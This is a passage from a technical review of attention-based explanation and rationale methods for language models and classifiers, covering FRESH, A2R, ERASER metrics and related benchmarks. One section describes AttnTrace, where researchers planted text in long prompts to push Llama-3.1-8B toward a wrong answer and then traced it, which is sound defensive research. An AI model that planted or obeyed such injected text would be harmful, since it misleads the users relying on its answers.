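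They also corrected for passages that attract attention regardless of the question. The program scores each passage a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracts this score from the first.

On LongMemEval, which asks questions about long chat histories, the ten passages that Llama-3.1-8B's selected heads ranked highest included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% for a method that averages all heads. The gap was much larger for the 70-billion-parameter version, 88.3% to 58.2%. But averaging did nearly as well on a test of claims about books, where the smaller model's top five passages included 95.4% of the relevant ones with all heads and 97.0% with the heads selected on LongMemEval.

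*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) reused the procedure on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, with 1,000 labelled samples. In both cases the scores measure attention from the question, before the model has generated anything. They can show what is relevant to the question, but they are the same whatever the model answers, so they can't explain a particular answer.

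#### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that change the answer. They built 1,000 prompts with altered facts, such as a text that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York. If the model answers "New York", it must have used the text. Because they built the prompts themselves, they knew where the evidence was without marking it by hand.

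They then ran the model on an unrelated text, copied one head's output from that run into the normal run, and measured how far the probability of "New York" fell. Among the heads that caused the largest drops, they looked for one that focused its attention on a few tokens. A single head chosen this way located the source of an answer better than using gradients or asking the model to cite its source. The tests mostly used short answers copied from the text, which is the easiest case for a head that tracks copying.

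A high attention score from the same head didn't always mean that the model had used the text. When the model ignored the text and answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to the place in the text where it should have found the answer. A program that picked rationales by these scores would have wrongly highlighted that place as the source of the answer. Increasing the attention to that place made the model answer from the text in 92% of these cases, so the information was available to it.

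Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MultAttnAttrib*, compared two ways of choosing heads for documents with text and images, using 90 items with labelled evidence. One ranks heads by their average attention to the evidence relative to the rest of the document. The other replaces the evidence with material from another document and ranks heads by how much their attention to that position falls. The second method consistently chose better heads, probably because it rules out heads that attend to a position regardless of its content. Tran and colleagues call the replacement test causal, but it measures the change in attention rather than in the answer, so it might not catch the problem that Basu and colleagues found.

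*RCStat* (2025) ranks heads by a statistic computed on the same text it explains, then scores parts of the prompt with the top heads, without using labels or removals.

### A test where average attention beat AT2

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) planted text in long prompts to make Llama-3.1-8B give a particular wrong answer. The researchers then checked whether each method ranked the planted text among its top five pieces of the prompt. The table gives precision, the share of those five that were planted.

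| Dataset | Average attention | AT2 | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

AT2 did better than average attention on the first three datasets and clearly worse on the last three. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads depend on the task, so coefficients learned on one kind of text may not suit another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found that general training worked about as well as training on the task, but they never tested planted text.

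Length could be another cause. AT2 adds up the attention on a piece of text, which favours long pieces, while Wang and colleagues' version of average attention divides by the number of tokens. This made little difference in the first three datasets, where they cut the prompts into 100-word pieces. The last three datasets used separate passages, whose lengths can vary.

AttnTrace beat both methods on all six datasets without selecting any heads. It averages all of them but changes two other things:

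- It scores a passage by its five most-attended tokens instead of all its tokens. Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage gathers on a few tokens, often full stops, and suspect that the model uses them to store a summary of the sentence.
- It repeats the scoring 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the results. When several passages support the same answer, they compete for attention and each looks less important. In a random subset, a passage has fewer competitors.

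These changes work better for finding passages than for finding individual words. A full stop with a high score can help identify the right sentence, but highlighting the full stop itself would not help a reader. The repeated scoring also slows AttnTrace, which takes 6 to 44 seconds per answer, compared with 1 to 4 for AT2.

Finding the planted text also doesn't necessarily explain the model. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so they fed GPT-5's answers to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention instead. On MuSiQue, this found 92% of the planted pieces, compared with 93% for Llama's own answers. Llama's attention evidently locates text that matches an answer, even if another model produced it.

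### Influence through earlier output

When a model reasons step by step, its final sentence may depend on parts of the prompt only through sentences it has already written. Suppose a prompt says that Ana had three apples, bought four more and gave two away. The model writes "After shopping, she had 7", then "7 − 2 = 5, so she has 5 left". When writing the last sentence, the model may attend to the "7" in its own text and hardly at all to the three and the four in the prompt.

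*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces these indirect effects. Its method, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

In the example, suppose the last sentence gets 0.7 of its influence from "After shopping, she had 7" and 0.3 from the sentence about giving two away. If the first two facts each contribute half of the influence on "After shopping, she had 7", each gets a score of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Both would score zero if we counted only direct influence.

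Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using attention multiplied by a gradient-based score. They measured the share of the necessary sentences that received roughly an equal part of the total score. CAGE raised this share from 0.52 to 0.62 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but made almost no difference with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model (0.41 and 0.40). In removal tests on the same problems, CAGE improved the scores for all four models.

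They didn't test AT2, which has the same gap. When AT2 is trained to explain a later sentence of an answer, its removals leave the earlier sentences in place. Blocking "three apples" would hardly change the probability of the last sentence while the model can still read "she had 7", so training does little to raise the coefficients of heads that attend to the original fact.

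## From scores to a rationale, and classifiers that see only the rationale

Attention gives every token a score, but a reader needs a highlighted passage. To produce one, a program has to merge the scores of word pieces and then select which words to keep. Different ways of merging and selecting can produce different rationales from the same scores.

### Merging word pieces

Take an invented sentence from a negative review:

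> The plot is dull and the jokes are painfully unfunny.

BERT's tokenizer might split "unfunny" into "un", "fun" and "ny", with attention weights of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.05. The word's score is 0.24 if the program adds the weights, 0.15 if it takes the highest, and 0.08 if it averages them.

Adding the weights of a word's pieces makes sense for softmax weights, because they are shares of one total and their sum is the whole word's share. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) add the weights in FRESH, their method from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. But the sum favours words with many pieces, which are often rare words or names.

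Adding sigmoid scores can push a word past the usual cut-off of 0.5 even when the layer scored every piece low. For example, three pieces that score 0.2 each add up to 0.6. The maximum and the average both avoid this problem, but the average can give a low score to a word whose meaning is in one piece.

### Cut-offs, top words and best spans

Suppose the program has added the pieces and now has these scores:

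| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| The | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.08 |
| is | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.30 |
| and | 0.02 |
| the | 0.02 |
| jokes | 0.10 |
| are | 0.05 |
| painfully | 0.14 |
| unfunny | 0.24 |

A fixed cut-off keeps every word above a set score. At 0.12, it keeps "dull", "painfully" and "unfunny". But softmax weights shrink as texts get longer, so the same cut-off might keep no words from a full review.

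The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring words wherever they are. With k = 3, it also keeps "dull", "painfully" and "unfunny".

The best-span rule keeps the run of k neighbouring words with the highest total score. When k = 3, it keeps "are painfully unfunny", which totals 0.43. This span includes "are", which scored 0.05, and leaves out "dull", the highest-scoring word in the sentence.

The second-highest total is 0.41, for "plot is dull". If the program had scored "unfunny" by the maximum of its word pieces' scores instead of their sum, "are painfully unfunny" would total only 0.34, and the highlight would move to "plot is dull" in the other half of the sentence.

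A span is easier to read than scattered words, but it can only cover evidence in one place. Both rules also highlight k words in every text, including texts that contain no evidence.

### How many words to keep

Researchers usually set k from human markings. Jain and colleagues took the average share of text that people had marked in each dataset and rounded it to the nearest ten percent. This gave 10% for Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports, here shortened to their abstracts), 20% for MultiRC (reading comprehension), and 30% for movie reviews. They also used 20% for two datasets without markings: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (single sentences from reviews), and AGNews (short news items).

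The figure for movie reviews differs greatly between the training and test sets. By Jain and colleagues' count, marked text makes up 9% of the average training review but 31% of the average test review, because DeYoung and colleagues had collected fuller markings for testing. A k of 30% therefore matches the test markings, while someone with only the training markings would have chosen 10%.

#### A different length for each text

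A single percentage can't suit every text, since one review may state its verdict in a phrase and another may spread it over a page. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the length separately for each text:

1. Rank the words by score and set a maximum length.
2. Mask the top word and measure how much the classifier's output changes.
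3. Repeat with the top two words, the top three, and so on up to the maximum.
4. Keep the length that changed the output most.

In the example sentence, masking "dull" might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, and masking "unfunny" as well might lower it to 0.30. If also masking "painfully" raises it to 0.35, the rationale is "dull" and "unfunny".

The method needs marked words only to set the maximum length, but it has to run the classifier once for each length it tries. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore increased the length in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

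With FRESH's fixed lengths as the maximum, the average rationale shrank from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AGNews, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. For attention scores with the top-k rule, the shorter rationales were less sufficient on all four datasets, meaning the kept words alone supported the prediction less well. Removing the shorter rationales had more effect than removing the fixed-length ones on MultiRC and Evidence Inference, but less on SST and AGNews. The result on SST and AGNews is odd, because the search could have chosen the full length whenever removing that many words changed the output most.

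A low maximum can also cut a rationale short. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", the rationale was only "incredibly" when its length was fixed at 20%. It was "incredibly dull" when the search allowed lengths up to 40% and could also choose the scoring method.

Jain and colleagues also tried a way to vary the length with less computation. They set a total number of words for the whole dataset, reserved a minimum for each text, and allocated the rest to the highest scores in any text. With the top-k rule, classifiers given only the selected words did about as well as before. With best spans, they did worse in all ten comparisons, by up to 4.3 points of F1.

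### When scores fragment

Highlighting scattered words instead of readable spans is a bigger problem in Chinese. Chinese versions of BERT usually treat each character as a token, but many insults and group names take several characters, and a single character can be ambiguous. For example, the term for people from Henan province, 河南人, has three characters, and a top-k rule might highlight only the middle one, which means "south".

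*ToxiTrace*, by Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), looks for whole toxic phrases in Chinese posts. It scores characters with gradients instead of attention, then uses sharp changes in the scores to mark spans. A span starts where a score is above the text's average and has jumped by more than the typical difference between neighbours. It ends where the score drops sharply and then levels off. The program scans the text in both directions and merges the results.

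For example, suppose seven characters score 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, and the third to fifth spell an insult. The average score is 0.38, and the typical difference between adjacent scores is 0.20. The left-to-right scan starts at 0.90 and stops there, because the next score is 0.30 lower and the one after it doesn't fall further. The right-to-left scan starts at 0.65 and continues to 0.90, so the merged span covers the whole insult. A rule that keeps the top 15% would highlight only one character.

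Li and colleagues also changed the training. They first trained a classifier on labels for whole posts and extracted spans from its gradients. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, then corrected these spans, and further training raised the gradients inside the corrected spans and lowered them elsewhere. The model therefore learned from marked spans, although no person marked them.

They tested the result on 2,533 toxic posts with human-marked spans. In the table, span F1 counts a span as found if it overlaps a marked one by more than half, and character F1 compares the highlights character by character.

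| Method | Span F1 | Character F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top characters | 37.5 | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
| Gradients, top 15% | 52.3 | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| Gradients, two-way scan | 65.1 | 55.2 | 2 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.9 | 77.6 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | 77.9 | 74.7 | 15 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 79.7 | about 1.5 hours |

The scan alone improved both measures by more than 12 points, with no change to the classifier. Attention scored worst, but Li and colleagues didn't try the scan on attention scores, so it's unclear how much of its deficit comes from the scores rather than the selection rule.

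Gemini's corrections account for only part of the gain from the extra training. When the classifier trained on its own uncorrected spans, span F1 still rose from 65.1 to 72.0. That version used more than document labels, because it also learned from a smaller Gemini model's arguments that each post was toxic and arguments that it was harmless.

### FRESH: a classifier that reads only the rationale

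All the rules so far produce a highlight for a classifier that has read the whole text, so the words outside the highlight may have affected its prediction. FRESH removes that possibility by adding another classifier:

1. Train a scoring model on full texts and document labels.
2. Use its scores to cut each text down to a rationale, with the top-k or best-span rule.
3. Train a new classifier on the rationales and the same document labels.
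4. To classify a new text, cut it down in the same way and give the new classifier only what remains.

Jain and colleagues tried gradients and [CLS] attention as scores. They used BERT or a closely related model for both the scoring model and the classifier. The scores don't have to be faithful to the scoring model, because the method discards that model's predictions.

Lei and colleagues had also hidden the unselected words from their classifier, but they trained the selecting network and the classifier together. Because selecting a word is a yes-or-no decision, their method couldn't calculate how a slightly different selection would change the loss. It had to sample selections at random and reinforce those that worked, which made training unstable. FRESH avoids this by training its two models one after the other, each in the ordinary way.

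#### What the design guarantees

FRESH guarantees that the final classifier receives no words from the document outside the rationale. If a rationale leaves out "Spielberg", the classifier doesn't receive that name. For tasks with a question, the classifier also receives the whole question, because FRESH shortens only the document.

The discarded words can still affect the outcome indirectly because the scoring model reads the full text. For example, "Spielberg" may change which other words receive high scores. The design doesn't show why those words score highly.

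The rationale also doesn't explain how the final classifier used the words in it. If the scoring model's attention tends to fall on exclamation marks in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, the final classifier could predict the label from the punctuation alone. The displayed rationale would contain everything the classifier read, but a person looking at the words around the punctuation would misunderstand the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

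The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier. If a company already uses a classifier that reads full texts, FRESH can replace it but can't explain its past decisions.

#### How much accuracy it costs

The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label. FRESH uses [CLS] attention here, and both FRESH and the method of Lei and colleagues use the top-k rule. The word counts are calculated from the average text lengths.

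| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | about 218 of 728 | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| SST | about 3 of 17 | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| AGNews | about 6 of 30 | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference | about 35 of 349 | .73 | .66 | .47 |
| MultiRC | about 59 of 297 | .68 | .63 | .64 |

FRESH loses almost no performance on movie reviews, but it keeps over 200 words of each, and reviewers tend to repeat their verdict. On SST it keeps about three words, which may be too few to include both "funny" and the "never" that reverses it.

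The movie result is also weaker evidence for [CLS] attention than it looks. The reviews exceed BERT's length limit, so Jain and colleagues added an LSTM and additive attention to their movie models, and the scores may have come from the additive attention instead.

Best spans gave similar results to top k. They scored slightly lower on movie reviews (.93) and AGNews (.88), slightly higher on Evidence Inference (.68), and the same on the other two datasets. Gradients did better than attention on MultiRC, reaching .67.

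Lei and colleagues' method, which Jain and colleagues rebuilt with BERT, scores slightly above FRESH on AGNews and MultiRC and well below it on the other datasets. Much of the difference comes from unstable training. Over five runs on SST, the older method's F1 ranged from .47 to .84, while FRESH stayed between .80 and .82. The older method also needed a search over 20 settings, and it often selected either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to force its rationales to the set length.

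#### People classifying from the rationales

Jain and colleagues also had people predict labels from the rationales alone, as the final classifier does. For 100 movie reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, three crowd workers read each rationale, chose a label, and rated the text's readability from 1 to 5. The majority label counted as the answer.

| Rationale | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
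|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | .99 | 3.82 | .87 | 4.16 |
| Random span | .84 | 3.80 | .65 | 3.49 |
| Random words | .65 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, span | .88 | 4.17 | .57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, top words | .84 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, span | .92 | 3.88 | .69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top words | .87 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.50 |

People classified 92% of movie reviews correctly from FRESH's spans and 84% from random spans. Readers can usually tell from a random stretch of about 200 words whether the reviewer liked the film. The gap is only eight reviews out of 100, so chance could account for much of it. On MultiRC the gap is four questions.

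The scattered words test the scores better, because random words rarely form a readable opinion. FRESH leads there by 22 points on movies (.87 to .65) and by 7 on MultiRC.

The study used the best-performing version of FRESH for each task, which wasn't necessarily the one with attention scores, so its results support the general design more than the use of attention.

### Pairing attention with hard selection

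Training the selector and the classifier together is noisy, and it can also leave the selector stuck on the wrong text. Suppose a beer review has one sentence about the smell and one about the colour, and the task is to predict the rating for smell. If the selector starts by picking the colour sentence, the classifier learns to predict the smell rating as well as it can from colour. When the selector later picks the smell sentence, the classifier does badly because it hasn't been trained on it, so training pushes the selector back to colour.

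*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this interlocking. In its numerical example, the loss is 2 when both networks settle on the worse sentence and 1 when both settle on the better one. But if only the selector switches to the better sentence, the loss rises to 10, so neither network can reduce the loss by changing alone.

Attention is less prone to this, because every sentence gets some weight and the classifier learns a little about each. The drawback is that low-weight sentences still affect the prediction. Yu and colleagues' method, A2R (attention-to-rationale), uses one set of attention weights in two ways:

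- An attention classifier reads the whole text, weighted by the attention.
- A rationale classifier reads only the parts with the highest weights, up to a set percentage.

Training reduces the sum of each classifier's prediction loss and a penalty for disagreement between the classifiers. It adjusts the attention weights using the attention classifier's loss and the penalty, which encourages the selected parts of the text to lead to the same prediction as the whole attention-weighted text. After training, the attention classifier is no longer needed, so the prediction comes from the selected text alone.

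To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the rationale classifier on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. After 20 passes of this training, the older joint method's rationales for smell had a word F1 of 11.0 against human markings, while A2R's had 46.3. For palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), both methods failed, with an F1 of 0.6. A version trained with attention alone also failed, so interlocking may not have caused the palate failures.

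In normal training, A2R improved F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with no real change for appearance. On movie reviews it reached 34.9, compared with 24.1 for the older method and 32.2 for a BERT version of that method. A2R used GloVe vectors and a recurrent network, so these results don't show how well it works on a pretrained encoder.

### Judging each sentence separately

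Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, run BERT on one sentence at a time, together with the claim or question if there is one, and predict a label from each sentence. The most confident prediction becomes the final label, and the sentence that produced it is the rationale, so the model needs no separate selector.

To train this without marked sentences, they give each sentence a weight that depends on its confidence c:

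> wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / (exp(c₁ / τ) + … + exp(cₙ / τ))
>
> Loss = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

Here lᵢ is the loss for the prediction from sentence *i*, and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The formula uses the same softmax as pooling attention but applies the weights to losses instead of vectors, so information from different sentences never mixes.

For the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages", the sentence "Crawford married four times" might have a loss of 0.1 and an irrelevant sentence a loss of 0.7. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.40. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces it to 0.16, so training gives the useful sentence more weight.

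This worked well on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia articles. The macro F1 was 90.1, compared with 90.2 for a BERT classifier that read the full input, and people had marked about 80% of the selected sentences. On MultiRC, the macro F1 was 65.2, compared with 67.3 for the full-input classifier.

The MultiRC result is suspicious because every question there takes at least two sentences to answer. Glockner and colleagues found that the model tended to answer "true" when a sentence shared many words with the proposed answer. The ordinary BERT classifier seems to depend on similar shortcuts, a weakness that its accuracy had hidden. Its F1 was 93.3 on questions that three single-sentence models all answered correctly, but only 11.8 on those that all three got wrong.

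The method failed on movie reviews, scoring a macro F1 of 53.3 compared with 90.1 for ordinary BERT. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for several sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". Training then has to make the model either predict "negative" from a sentence of pure praise or become less confident about such sentences, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On the development set, the model identified 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones.

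The maximum loss for sigmoid attention has the same problem with reviews. Sentences shown alone also lose context, such as who a pronoun refers to, so Glockner and colleagues recommend showing the selected sentence within the original text.

### One model that classifies and selects

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) let the classifier read the full text, so there is no guarantee that its prediction depends only on the rationale. In a single run, their model, the rationalized transformer predictor, outputs a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each token and each possible label.

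The classification part trains on complete texts. To train the scores, the program makes two altered copies of each text, one with the low-scoring tokens faded out and the other with the high-scoring tokens faded out. It fades a token by blending its vector with a blank vector. The same model classifies both copies, and training adjusts the scores so that the correct label is easy to predict from the first copy and hard to predict from the second. This training doesn't teach the model to classify the altered copies, so the scores have to adapt to the classifier.

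The model also produces spans without a separate rule for choosing the best span. For each word it outputs a strength w and a width σ, and the word adds w × exp(−d² / σ) to the raw score of any word d places away. With w = 4 and σ = 2, a word adds 2.4 to each neighbour and 0.5 to each word two places away. Training favours large widths, so high scores form continuous passages.

Brinner and Zarrieß compared the scores with human markings on movie reviews and on abstracts about invasive species, labeled with the hypotheses they address. The table gives AUPRC, which is higher when the scores rank marked words first. The figures come from the revised version, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025).

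| Method | Movie reviews | Biology abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .316 | .220 |
| Shapley values | .442 | .309 |
| A2R | .474 | .268 |
| Selector and classifier trained together | .516 | .272 |
| Single model | .567 | .445 |
| Model trained on marked words | .670 | .557 |

The original publication reported .558 and .436 for the single model, so the revision changed these scores little. The single model's lead is much larger on the abstracts, probably in part because an abstract can have several labels. The model scores words separately for each label, while A2R and the older joint method produce one rationale for all labels.

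A2R ranks below the older joint method on both datasets, although it was well ahead in Yu and colleagues' own experiments. Either interlocking was not the main obstacle in this comparison, or A2R's advantage depends on the setup.

The single model classified movie reviews slightly better than an ordinary classifier, with an F1 of .975 compared with .965. That is a difference of roughly two reviews in a test set of about 200, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. The model's classifier reads the whole text, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that FRESH had on short sentences, but a word outside the rationale may still have affected the prediction.

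## How well the rationales match human annotations

Researchers test plausibility by comparing a method's scores with the words that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark does this for seven datasets, whose texts range from a pair of short sentences to a full clinical trial report.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Tokens per text | Share marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
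| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | – |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer is correct | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
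| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

The share marked is the percentage of each training text that the original annotators highlighted. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree on every word.

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as substantial or better, but the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents, and the movie review figure is probably too high. Two people marked each review, and the researchers compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own marks. This gave a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.69, which suggests that the "majority" consisted of the words both people had marked. In that case, about 31% of the words one person marked were words the other had not. Comparing the two people directly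 would give an F1 of about 0.69 instead of the reported 0.80, and a program could hardly be expected to agree with a reader more closely than another reader does.

The datasets also differ in what annotators were asked to mark. In most, they marked whole sentences, so "the" and "of" count as evidence if they fall inside the right sentence. The average marked passage is 31 tokens in FEVER and 110 in BoolQ, but 8 in the movie reviews and 2 in e-SNLI. A method that puts nearly all its weight on one decisive word will therefore look worse on FEVER than on e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence if the first neither implied nor contradicted it.

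### What incomplete markings cost

When annotators skip some of the evidence, a method loses points for finding it. The fuller movie markings cover 19.10% of the text in the validation reviews, and the original markings cover 7.45%. Suppose the fuller markings include all the original ones, and a program highlights exactly the fuller set. Against the original markings, its recall is 1 but its precision is only 7.45 / 19.10, or 0.39. Its F1 is therefore 0.56, compared with 1 against the fuller markings.

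The problem is worse in Evidence Inference, where the marked share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. The same calculation gives a precision of 0.31. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for all 200 movie reviews in the test set, but only for some of the test texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ.

### Measuring agreement

Token F1 compares the highlighted and marked words individually, while span F1 compares whole passages. For span F1, ERASER divides the number of tokens two passages share by the number that either one covers, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If a reader marked "painfully unfunny" and the program highlighted "are painfully unfunny", the passages share two of three words, so they match. If the program highlighted only "unfunny", the result would be exactly 0.5, so the passages would not match.

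Both measures need a cut-off, whereas average precision and AUPRC use only the order of the scores. For example, a reader might mark "plot is dull" and "painfully unfunny" in the sentence "The plot is dull and the jokes are painfully unfunny", which has the attention scores from the earlier example.

| Rank | Word | Marked? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | unfunny | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
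| 3 | painfully | Yes | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 4 | jokes | No | |
| 5 | plot | Yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | are | No | |
| 7 | is | Yes | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The average precision, which MAP averages over all examples, is the mean of the last column, 0.90. It is below 1 partly because the reader marked "is", a word no sensible method would rank highly.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every possible cut-off in the same ranking. Average precision is one way to calculate that area. Another is to join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.89 here.

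These numbers mean little without the AUPRC of random scores for comparison. In a long text, that is close to the share of marked tokens. In a short text it is higher, because a few marked tokens ranked near the top by chance raise it a lot. A random order of the ten words above would have an average precision of about 0.61.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on ERASER

The ERASER baseline provides attention, gradient and LIME scores for the same trained classifier. These are the AUPRC results for the five datasets on which it used BERT.

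| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | .417 | .385 | .280 | .259 |
| MultiRC | .244 | .224 | .208 | .186 |
| CoS-E | .606 | .585 | .544 | .594 |
| FEVER | .235 | .232 | .291 | .244 |
| e-SNLI | .395 | .416 | .513 | .357 |

Attention ranks first on three datasets, which DeYoung and colleagues took as support for earlier findings that attention tends to produce plausible rationales. That support looks weaker when attention is compared with the random baseline. Attention scores .158 above random on movie reviews and .058 above on MultiRC, but only .012 above on CoS-E, where it gets its highest score, .606. On FEVER it does slightly worse than random, although the classifier has an F1 of .870.

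The random score for CoS-E is surprisingly high, given that people marked about 27% of the tokens. This could be because the scoring covered only the question, while the 27% is a share of the question and answer choices together.

LIME clearly does best on e-SNLI and FEVER. It deletes random words many times to estimate what each word contributes, which works fairly well for the 16 tokens of an e-SNLI example but much less well when the same number of deletions has to cover the 774 tokens of a movie review. Length can't fully explain the results, though, since FEVER and MultiRC texts are about equally long and LIME trails attention on MultiRC. The results support using attention for movie reviews, where it leads LIME by a large margin and gradients by a small one, but they don't support a general ranking of the three methods.

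#### Two scores that look too good

On the two datasets with the longest texts, the model used GloVe vectors in place of BERT, and attention seems to do spectacularly well.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | .506 | .016 | .014 | .014 |
| BoolQ | .525 | .072 | .073 | .074 |

Attention scored 36 times better than chance at finding the evidence in clinical trial reports, but probably only because most of the attention scores were tied. The classifier had barely learned its task, and its gradients did no better than chance.

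If every token has the same score, only two cut-offs are possible, highlighting nothing or highlighting everything. Highlighting everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, the share of marked tokens. Highlighting nothing has a recall of 0, and software conventionally sets its precision to 1. A straight line between these two points has an area under it of

> (1 + p) / 2

For *p* = .014 this is .507, almost exactly the reported .506. A method that doesn't distinguish between words would score above one half.

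Whether this happens depends on the software. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.binary_auprc* computes AUPRC as average precision, which would be .014 if all scores tied. By default, TensorFlow interpolates the counts of correct and incorrect tokens rather than the precision, which also gives .014. But the explanation-testing library ferret, which cites ERASER's code for its F1 scores, joins the points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines.

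Tied attention weights are plausible in texts this long. The average softmax weight over 4,761 tokens is about 0.0002, so rounding to three decimal places would turn nearly all of them into zero. On Evidence Inference, removing the words that attention ranked highest also changed the prediction about as little as removing random words.

BoolQ fits less well. With *p* = .074, the formula gives .537 instead of .525, so either the marked share was lower than the share inferred from the random score, or only some of the scores tied. The artefact is therefore possible but not established. Even so, neither figure is good evidence that attention found the right words.

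### Predictive words that are not evidence

A rationale can differ from human annotations even when the method correctly identifies the words the classifier relied on. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi et al., 2020) gives the example "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." The word "horror" can help a classifier predict the label because horror films tend to get lower ratings, but no expert would mark it, since the evidence is that the film lacks cohesion.

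A model can't learn this difference from document labels alone, since "horror" and "lacks cohesion" both predict the label. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a model needs at least some marked examples to extract evidence, meaning text that lets a person check a prediction quickly. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on "horror" must include the word, so it loses points in every comparison with human markings.

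The argument shows that labels can't guarantee good evidence. How much is lost in practice depends on how often the words that predict a label differ from the words that are evidence for it. Measuring this loss requires comparing models trained with and without marked words.

### What marked words add

Pruthi and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks. For movie reviews, they had 25,000 labelled training reviews and another 1,200 in which Zaidan and colleagues had marked the evidence. For propaganda in news articles, they had about 10,800 labelled training sentences and used word markings for 5% of them.

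Their own model fine-tunes one BERT jointly to classify the text and to tag each token as evidence or not. It tags with a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses the tags for a whole text together, so a token is more likely to count as evidence if its neighbour does. All texts train the classifier, but only those with marked evidence train the tagger.

In one version, the tagger also uses the predicted label. This makes it more likely to mark "brilliant" as evidence in a review classified as positive and less likely in one classified as negative. A user can also request evidence for each label. For one mixed review, the model returned "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" for negative and "an enjoyable movie and a good time" for positive.

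The table gives token F1 as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Movie reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring words by attention, no marked words in training | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained on marked words | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Tagger without the classifier | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Joint model, tagging from attention weights | 45.2 | 41.0 |
| Joint model, tagging from BERT vectors | 45.4 | 41.5 |
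| Joint model with predicted labels | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| Joint model with true labels | 46.8 | 45.0 |

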